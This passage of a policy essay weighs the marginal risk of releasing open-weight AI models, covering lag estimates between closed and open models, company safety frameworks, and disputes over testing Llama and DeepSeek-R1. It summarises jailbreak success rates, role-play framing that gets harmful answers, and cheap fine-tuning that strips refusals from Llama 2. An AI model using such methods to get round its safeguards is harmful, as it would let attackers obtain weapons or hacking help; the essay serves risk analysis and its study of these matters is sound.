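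The card also reports that Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play or worded indirectly. It recommends that businesses add their own filters, which is sensible for a company building a chatbot but won't stop an attacker.

A model that matches existing ones but costs far less to run could give many more attackers the same abilities. Inkling-Small has 276 billion weights, against Inkling's 975 billion, and a compressed version can run on a single high-end Nvidia chip. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that it still scored slightly higher than Inkling on several programming tests. But DeepSeek V4 Flash was already available at almost the same size and with similar scores, so Inkling-Small probably didn't add much risk.

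The decision to publish looks reasonable. But Thinking Machines needed all three kinds of test to support its claim that the release would add little risk, so a marginal-risk argument still requires testing.

### Choosing a baseline

Thinking Machines compared its models with other open-weight models. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, and a different one could have led to a different answer.

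In biology, the most common baseline has been web search. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found language models didn't significantly improve access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet alone. But in the March 2026 trial described earlier, novices with leading models did far better than those with only internet search. An open model as good as those in the trial would probably add a lot of risk compared with web search, but it might add almost none compared with another open model of the same quality.

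If the baseline is a closed model, the marginal risk of an open release depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work. Publishing an equally capable open model adds a great deal of risk if those safeguards stop most attackers, and much less if attackers routinely get past them. Kapoor and colleagues want analysts to examine the safeguards rather than assume that a closed release is safe. The comparison should also allow for the provider's ability to improve its safeguards later.

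The best baseline depends on the decision. A developer choosing whether to publish should compare its model with what attackers can get at the time, including open models that someone has already stripped of refusals. What attackers can get may change quickly, as it did when two stronger open models came out during OpenAI's gpt-oss study. A government that wants to know how much danger open weights have created over several years needs an older, fixed baseline, because comparing each model only with the last one won't show the total.

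### Small increases and first releases

Suppose eight open-weight releases each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level. Each increase looks minor, but together they raise the risk by about 48% (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). Fifteen such releases would more than double it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns about this problem and calls for developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

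Developers could also compare each new model with a fixed reference, such as the best open-weight model of two years earlier. They would have to allow for any improvement in society's defences since then, or they would overstate the danger. Even this wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the eight releases might come from eight companies. Each could honestly report adding only 5%, and none would be responsible for the total.

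The reply is weakest for the first open-weight model to cross a dangerous threshold. Nearly all of that model's risk is marginal because there is no comparable model to download. For instance, if Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April 2026, it couldn't have argued that attackers already had an open model with the same hacking skills.

Concordia AI and Z.AI's rule reserves the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This may be a weakness, because a model that only matches the best closed one could still be far ahead of anything people can download. A model's distance from the best existing open model seems a better guide to what publishing it would add.

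A developer also has to do some testing to find out whether its model is the first. General benchmarks give only a rough indication. Kimi K3 did well on them but poorly at exploiting browsers, and another model could do the opposite.

### Rivals' releases in company safety policies

Some AI companies have written a version of the reply into their own rules. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions for doing so:

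- It must confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

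The conditions would prevent the crudest use of the clause, in which a company copies whatever its least careful rival does. But OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. A mistake would also be much more serious with an open-weight release than with a hosted model, whose safeguards OpenAI can restore if it finds it has misjudged the risk.

By contrast, the current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July 2026, has no clause that lowers a requirement when a rival releases something dangerous. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from the stricter measures that Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt but won't promise to follow alone. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever others did. Anthropic now argues that if one company paused while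 others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

The policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it'll delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it'll delay until it matches them. Neither commitment applies if a competitor without strong safety measures is as advanced as Anthropic, though the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Its plan to maintain existing protections against chemical and biological weapons doesn't depend on what competitors do.

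GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that it's better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow. It adds that the effect of the change will depend partly on how other companies react. If they lower their standards in response, Anthropic's policy could help create the conditions it was written for. Europe's rules also make some allowance for comparable models.

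In July 2026 David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, used similar reasoning to argue for weaker safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue, and cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused. The example supports allowing more defensive work, but not removing every restriction that a Chinese model lacks, since some restricted tasks may be dangerous whichever model performs them.

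### Counting the defensive benefits

A release can also reduce risk by helping defenders, and a full account of marginal risk has to include this. A recent example is Hugging Face's investigation of the July 2026 attack on its systems. To analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the company had to give an AI model large amounts of real attack code. Commercial models refused much of this work, and Fortune identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

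Hugging Face then used Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI agents reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would usually have taken days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company. The company advises other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

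Only part of this benefit clearly depended on open weights. A closed provider could have solved the refusals by exempting trusted defenders, as Anthropic's policy allows, if it could approve them quickly enough during an attack. That wouldn't have kept the data on Hugging Face's own machines. But another open model of similar quality would have added little to the investigation, because GLM-5.2 was already available. Anyone who discounts a new model's harms because similar models exist should discount its defensive benefits in the same way.

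The balance between offence and defence also differs between fields. Kapoor and colleagues argue that automated analysis favours defenders in cybersecurity because they have better access to their own systems. The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* argues that the balance generally favours attackers. In its example, an advanced model might help scientists develop a vaccine against a deadly pathogen, but many people would die before the vaccine was ready. Both arguments could be right about their own examples, so a developer shouldn't use a model's value to security teams to excuse the help it might give with biological weapons.

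Defensive benefits are a stronger argument against withholding a model permanently than against testing it before release. A month of testing delays most of the benefits by a month, which could matter a great deal during an attack but often won't. The developer can reduce the harm from this delay by giving defenders access while the tests continue, as Z.AI did when it let security partners use GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights.

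## How soon other developers catch up

A model that adds a lot of risk today may add little in six months, once other developers have published models with the same abilities. Some people therefore argue that restraint by one developer only delays a dangerous capability. Uren (2026) took this view in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had just warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren took their reasoning to be that nobody could keep AI's hacking abilities in well-meaning hands any longer, and he agreed.

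The argument assumes that other developers will soon reach the same ability and that at least one of them will publish its model's weights. Researchers estimate how long this takes by measuring the lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones.

### Four to seven months in cyber

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the lag for cyber attack in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 from June. AISI first gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks in areas such as web attacks and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit a data analyst who knows little about security, while the eight hardest typically require more than ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, closed models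 released four months earlier. V4 Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a model has to complete 32 steps in order, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind the best models on this test, so AISI's overall figure of four to seven months describes GLM-5.2 better.

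In internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, AISI had found a lag of six to ten months. The gap seems to have narrowed, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no active defenders, and AISI can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of what it's doing in a long task.

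The open models were much cheaper to run. A full-length attempt at a network, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Extra computing can make a big difference, though not on a step the model can never complete. The Decoder reports that in a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours when it had two million tokens, and tasks that take 10.5 hours when it had ten million. Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind. An attacker willing to spend more on a cheap open model might not have to wait that long.

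### Turning test scores into months

America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, tested V4 Pro too and put it about eight months behind. Its estimate covers software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics as well as cyber. To combine the results, CAISI adapted item response theory, a method that exam researchers use to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. The AI models are the students and the test tasks are the questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's chance of success is:

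p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, giving each of the five domains equal weight. It then puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten.

V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI measures the lag in months by finding when the best American models were at V4 Pro's level. GPT-5, released about eight months before V4 Pro, had performed similarly.

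DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI's figure is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two non-public tests, which a developer would have had trouble preparing for.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber, it was similar to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. This is consistent with AISI's result. The scores below come from CAISI's assessment.

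| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ExploitBench (attacks on part of the Chrome browser) | No score | 21.4% | 57.2% | 40.7% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 39.3% | 65.6% | 70.5% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 43.8% | 41.7% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| FrontierScience (olympiad science problems) | 73.5% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 79.0% |
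| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

A single ability score doesn't show how much these gaps vary between skills. V4 Pro was far behind the best models in hacking but almost level with them in mathematics, where the test has become too easy to tell them apart. An average that gives the two equal weight is a poor guide for someone worried about cyber attacks.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, also object to judging every generation of models by one fixed set of tests, since each test reflects the period when it was made. CAISI's method partly avoids this problem because it can link old and new models through tests that some of them share. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, adds that a lag measures the age of the ability an open model has matched, not how far the model is from the best closed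 one. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was only four months behind in cyber, but on ExploitBench it scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview, which already existed.

### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the lag several times and collects the results in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds an estimate based on the length of task a model can complete. Raschka's estimate, the most recent, uses a general index of ability.

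| Date | Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---:|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since 2023 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | Length of task completed | About 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
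| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, best open-weight model | 93 days |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability, best American open-weight model | 177 days |

Some of the variation comes from different definitions of catching up. For its May estimate, Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch had required the open model's estimated score to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap would have been six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

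The lag also depends on when it is measured. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, according to Raschka, and 93 days behind a month later only because time had passed. The same applies to Epoch's cyber estimate, which is based on GLM-5.3. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that this model scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). If Z.AI published the weights at the end of August, as it had planned, the lag at that point was roughly four to six months. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

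A lag in months also implies a difference in ability. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a model with a 4.4-month lead can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

### Differences between fields

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, puts open models four months behind the frontier on a popular index of standard tests, but up to eight months behind on METR's measure of task length. AISI suggests that developers behind the frontier may concentrate more on well-known tests, or that open models may struggle more with long, independent tasks. Either could make an open model look closer to the frontier on short test questions than in a real attack. The abilities a developer gains by distilling a closed model may also vary by field, since the provider's filters can keep some of them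 out of the model's answers.

There seems to be no published estimate of the lag for help with biological weapons. CAISI tested how often GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions and in how much detail, but not whether its answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results.

The closest evidence may be OpenAI's 2025 test of gpt-oss. In biology, a maliciously trained version of the model at best roughly matched o3, a closed model released less than four months earlier. OpenAI made both models, so the test gives little idea of how soon a different company would have caught up.

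### Sudden jumps

Other developers may not match the next advance as quickly as the last one. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had observed since it began testing. AISI cautioned in July that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag didn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps. A lag can be measured only once another developer has caught up, so averages of past lags leave out the abilities that are proving hardest to copy.

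In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyber attacks by itself, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Epoch's cyber index still puts GLM-5.3 slightly lower, at 160 to Mythos Preview's 165. The lag therefore seems to have held through one large jump in capability, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it in planning, but one case is weak evidence.

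Trends in the lag are even less reliable. In June, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended a line through one benchmark's results and projected that the gap would reach zero around 3 December. Doubleword presented this as a joke and warned against relying on a single benchmark. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. The leading models had kept improving, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch's general index than expected from an earlier trend (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

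### If followers arrive within six months

In the invented example from earlier, if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model after six months, the test can affect only six months of harm instead of 24, and it prevents 12 units of harm instead of 48. That is less than the 20 units of benefit lost to the delay, so the developer should skip the test. The same is true for any lag between four and eight months, when the test would prevent between 8 and 16 units.

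Even this may overstate what the test can achieve. The frontier lag is the right window for a company considering whether to publish one of the best closed models. For a company that already makes open-weight models, the right window is the time until another open-weight model matches its own, which can be much shorter. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out about six weeks after GLM-5.2 and beat it on ExploitBench by 32% to 21%, according to CAISI. With a six-week window, the test in the example would prevent only 3 units of harm.

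This is a strong argument against one company running an expensive test alone, but a weaker one for every company skipping testing. If all the developers near the frontier ran the test, none of them would release an untested model six months later, and the window would lengthen again. The argument also does not count against cheap tests. A test that cost 5 units would be worth running if the window were longer than two and a half months.

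### Time for defenders to prepare

The same lag can be a reason for more care. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If defenders have only four to seven months, each extra week is a larger share of that time than it would be of a longer lag. Z.AI planned to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking skill, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is 7% to 12% of a four-to-seven-month lag.

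Defenders can do a lot in a few months. Fasano and colleagues report that selected organisations with access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. However, Anthropic has an interest in showing that restricting the model was worthwhile, and fixing a flaw takes further work after it is found. The PHP2Shell repair took ten weeks, which would be between a third and more than half of the lag. A two-week delay might give a browser maker time to send out an update but would help a project like PHP much less.

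A test that finds a danger also lets defenders prepare for it, which changes the calculation. In the example, the follower's model would cause 90 units of expected harm in the 18 months after it arrives. The test catches 40% of dangers, so defenders would have warning of 36 of those units. If they prevented 22% of the harm they were warned about, they would avoid about 8 units. Together with the 12 units from the first six months, this would offset the 20 units of benefit lost to the delay.

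Whether defenders could do this depends on the danger and on whether the developer tells them about it. In cybersecurity, 22% seems achievable if the flaws are easy to patch. In biology, six months is a short time to develop a vaccine or improve the screening of DNA orders in many countries, so a delay of a few weeks would probably achieve little unless a specific fix were nearly ready.

### Whether followers will publish their weights

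A developer that catches up can still keep its model's weights private. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although Alibaba has published the weights of many other models. Meta also withheld the weights of Muse Spark, and DeepSeek now sets safety conditions for publishing its most capable weights. Followers could also run short of money. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese open-weight developers will have trouble raising funds, possibly before the end of 2026, and that this will affect their models' abilities three to nine months later.

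Suppose a follower publishes an equally dangerous model after six months with probability *q*, and otherwise the exposure window lasts the full 24 months. The average window is then 6*q* + 24(1 − *q*) months. The test in the example is worth running if the average window is longer than ten months, so *q* must be below about 78%. A developer therefore still has good reason to test unless it is fairly sure that a follower will publish.

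But only one follower has to publish. If each company that reaches the capability has an even chance of publishing, *q* is 75% with two companies and 88% with three. In late 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the open-weight frontier, and American companies have since joined them. Amazon, for example, published the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December 2026.

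A funding squeeze or a new rule in China could lead several of these companies to stop publishing models at the same time. Even then, other developers might still catch up, but later. By Raschka's figures, Amazon Ergo is about six months behind the best closed models, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months behind. Losing every Chinese release would roughly double the general lag, provided that Amazon or another American developer kept publishing and could keep up without Chinese models to learn from.

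## Disputes over testing Llama and DeepSeek

Meta and DeepSeek have published some of the best-known open-weight models, and critics have accused both of releasing them without enough evidence that they were safe. Meta described its tests of the early Llama models in some detail. DeepSeek published very little about safety when it released R1 and added more only after outside reviewers asked for it.

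### Llama 2

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, a few months after the first LLaMA leaked. *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023) describes red-teaming by more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law. Meta used the harmful answers these testers drew out to train the models further. For the smallest model, the number of prompts per tester per hour that triggered a harmful answer fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Meta held back a version with 34 billion weights because it hadn't had time to red-team that version sufficiently.

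The paper gives much less detail about weapons. Testers checked whether the models could help produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and Meta called the findings "marginal" without giving results.

Critics soon showed that the refusals were easy to remove. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed them from the largest chat model with one graphics chip and less than $200. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* (Gopal et al., 2023) describes a hackathon where participants asked two versions of Llama 2 how to obtain a pandemic virus. The original usually refused, while the version without refusals gave some participants nearly all the key information, according to the researchers. But no comparison group used only the internet, so the exercise couldn't show how much the model had added.

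### The Llama 3 studies

Meta included that comparison when it tested Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies of whether the model helped people plan or carry out attacks.

The cyber study had 62 volunteers from inside Meta, half experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each person first attempted a hacking challenge with internet access, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Meta compared how many attack phases they completed in each. A companion paper, *CyberSecEval 3* (Wan and colleagues, 2024), reports that novices completed about 22% more phases with the model and experts about 6% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant.

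Everyone used the model in the second round, so any practice gained in the first would have made the model look more helpful. That makes the lack of a clear benefit somewhat more convincing. But the study had only 31 people, each serving as their own comparison. By a standard calculation, a study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about half a standard deviation (2.8 ÷ √31 ≈ 0.5), where the standard deviation measures how much the change between rounds varies from person to person. The study could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

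In the chemical and biological study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, while others had some scientific or operational experience. The control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code, and hundreds of relevant scientific papers already loaded. Specialists then scored each plan on criteria such as scientific accuracy, detail and probability of success.

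Meta found no significant benefit from either the 70B or the 405B model, even when it examined chemical and biological plans separately. It concluded that the release carried a low risk of increasing such attacks. The paper says that Meta checked beforehand that the sample was large enough, but it doesn't give the number of teams or their scores, so readers can't tell how large a benefit the study could have missed. A written plan is also weak evidence of whether someone could do the laboratory work.

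These studies addressed the right question. Their main omission was testing what attackers could do by modifying the model. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight developer that had reported such testing before gpt-oss.

### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* in July 2024, on the day Meta released the 405B model. He argued that open models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them. For misuse by individuals, he proposed asking whether a model gave them more than they could quickly find on Google, which is close to the comparison in Meta's studies. He also expected large institutions to use their greater computing power to defend against small groups using the same models.

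He made a different argument about hostile states, which he said are good at espionage and would probably steal closed models anyway, so keeping American models closed would mainly deprive smaller companies and universities of them. This is a serious point about a state like China, but it is weaker for criminals, who would find it much harder to steal a well-guarded model.

Mark Zuckerberg became more cautious about open-sourcing models as Meta's ambitions grew. In *Personal Superintelligence*, from July 2025, he wrote that AI surpassing humans would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He had already said in an April 2024 interview that Meta wouldn't release a model if a qualitative change in its abilities made that irresponsible.

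### Llama in Chinese military research

In November 2024, Pomfret and Pang reported for Reuters that Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's main research body, had built a military tool on an early Llama model with 13 billion weights. The tool, ChatBIT, was meant to gather and process intelligence and answer questions for military decision-makers. The researchers said it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but they didn't explain how they had measured this or say whether the military had put ChatBIT into service.

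Meta said the use was unauthorised. Its head of AI research, Joelle Pineau, noted that the researchers had trained ChatBIT on only about 100,000 military dialogues and doubted that this had achieved much. A few days later Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

The report is good evidence that a licence can't stop a foreign military from using downloaded weights. It doesn't show that Llama gave China's armed forces an ability they would otherwise have lacked, since Chinese companies were already publishing capable models of their own. Stricter testing would probably not have prevented the military use. Summarising documents and answering questions are ordinary uses of a language model, so a test for dangerous capabilities would have found nothing unusual.

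### The "uniquely enable" test

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and other companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. Meta (2025) did so in its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February. The accompanying announcement, Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), still argued for openness, saying that free access to powerful technology increases competition and innovation.

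The framework starts from catastrophic outcomes, such as the spread of biological weapons to people with little skill. For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are essential steps towards it. In one scenario, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network without human help at any stage. A model reaches the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario wouldn't occur without that particular model. Meta would then stop development unless it could reduce the risk. Even if a model only gives significant help towards a scenario, Meta must reduce the risk to a moderate level before releasing the model.

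The word "uniquely" makes the critical level hard to reach. If two companies each had a model that could carry out the network attack, neither model would be unique, because the attack would still be possible with the other. The threshold for release has a milder form of the same problem. Meta's definition of an uplift study lets the control group use existing AI models, so small increases could add up unnoticed.

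In *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but found worrying omissions and ambiguities in the framework. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, described the cyber thresholds as very high and the proposed safeguards as unpromising. Meta conceded that evaluation methods weren't good enough to set numerical limits for what counts as significant help, so senior managers would make the final judgement.

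The first major release under the framework was Llama 4, in April 2025. According to its model card, Meta tested whether the models could help with weapons and cyber attacks, and found no risk of them plausibly enabling catastrophic cyber outcomes. Meta didn't publish detailed results like those for Llama 3. Özcan and colleagues objected that Meta had published no assessment of the models against its own framework, though the framework didn't commit it to publishing one. Llama 4 performed below expectations, so it may well have been safe to release, but outsiders had to rely on Meta's own account.

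### Meta's second framework

Meta later replaced this document with a stricter and more detailed one, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The main differences are:

| | February 2025 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Cyber, chemical and biological | The same, plus loss of control |
| When a model needs safeguards before release | It gives significant help towards a threat scenario | It could "substantially contribute" to one |
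| Critical level | Stop development unless safeguards are adequate | Continue only if catastrophic risks are acceptable |
| Baseline for deciding which outcomes count | Existing tools and resources | Existing tools, without general-purpose AI |
| Published evidence | No firm commitment | A report for each leading model released |

The new baseline removes part of the "uniquely enable" problem. An outcome no longer falls outside the framework because another company's AI model has already made it possible. The word "uniquely" remains in only one of the two routes to the critical level.

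The second version also has different rules for open weights, which correct the main gap in the Llama 3 studies. If Meta might publish a model's weights, it trains the model further in the dangerous field to estimate the most an attacker could get from it. It also assumes attackers can keep training the model to defeat its safeguards. If Meta later makes a hosted model downloadable, it has to update its published report.

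Some of the numbers are less suitable for models with open weights. Meta's example of an acceptable result in biology is a model that refuses or safely answers at least 80% of a set of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when testers use typical jailbreaks. Neither figure means much once an attacker has trained away the refusals.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark Open

In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model, unlike its Llama models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* found that, before safeguards, the model had likely reached the high-risk level for chemical and biological weapons. For the next version, the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) couldn't rule out high risk for those weapons or for cyber attacks. Meta released both models after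 adding several layers of safeguards.

Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, a group of models small enough to run on a laptop. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that Meta also planned to publish the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg called a balance of power the foundation of safety and argued against leaving advanced AI to a few institutions. He also gave Meta's independent board authority over the safety criteria for releases, according to Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models*.

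Meta released the larger model, Muse Spark Open, on 15 October. It has 816 billion weights but can run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model had extra safety training and met the release thresholds of a newer policy, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. The announcement doesn't state those thresholds. It refers readers to a model card for detailed results, and Meta promises a full evaluation report later.

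That report should address whether the safeguards trained into the weights are enough on their own. Meta had needed several layers of safeguards to bring the closed Muse Spark models down to an acceptable risk, and a downloaded model keeps only those trained into its weights. The most useful evidence would be tests of a version that Meta had deliberately trained for dangerous tasks, as its second framework requires. Ideally, Meta would have published such evidence before the release.

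Meta keeps its strongest models closed. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that Meta hadn't decided whether to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.3. Meta has kept Muse Wonder, a more advanced model, proprietary. According to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026), Meta's AI chief Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. This practice gives Meta some experience with a hosted model before it publishes a related one. It is also somewhat at odds with Zuckerberg's recent suggestion, which Kitson mentions, that competitors' secrecy about their most powerful models could be dangerous.

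### The release of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 under a licence that allowed almost any use. Others quickly copied the training method described in the accompanying paper. The paper gave detailed scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. It said that a final stage of training, meant to make the model helpful and harmless, made R1 refuse some questions in a Chinese factual test. But it reported no tests of whether the model could help with cyber attacks or weapons.

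Outsiders quickly found that R1's refusals were weak. Researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts with an automated jailbreaking method, and R1 failed to block any of them. OpenAI's o1-preview failed to block 26%, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B failed to block 96%, so R1 wasn't much worse than the leading American open-weight model of the time.

Amodei made a more serious accusation in a February 2025 interview on the ChinaTalk podcast. He said that in Anthropic's tests, DeepSeek's model had produced information about biological weapons that was hard to find on Google or in textbooks, and that it had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested. He didn't think DeepSeek's current models were literally dangerous, but he thought later ones might be, and he urged the company to take safety seriously.

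Amodei didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested or give its scores. He also ran a competitor and had just called for tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gave sceptics a reason to ask for more evidence. In SecureBio's tests that summer, described earlier, an updated R1 scored a few points lower than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its threshold for high biological risk. This suggests R1 could give dangerous answers without being much help to a novice, which is consistent with Amodei's view that it wasn't yet dangerous.

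### The safety report in *Nature*

DeepSeek gave its fullest account of R1's safety in September 2025, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo and colleagues, 2025). According to an editorial in the journal, reviewers noticed that the first draft didn't estimate how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. DeepSeek added a section on safety in response.

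The new material compares R1 with rival models on public safety tests and on 1,120 questions that DeepSeek wrote. It also covers many languages and jailbreaks. DeepSeek concluded that R1's built-in safety was moderate, about the same as that of the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and much better when combined with the company's "risk control system", which screens requests and answers.

DeepSeek acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning could make such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could remove the model's protections. The favourable result depends on a filter that people who download R1 have to set up themselves, which an attacker won't do. The tests also mainly measured whether answers were unsafe, and didn't measure how much those answers would help someone carry out an attack.

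The review improved public knowledge of R1, but it came eight months after the release, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights.

### CAISI's 2025 evaluation

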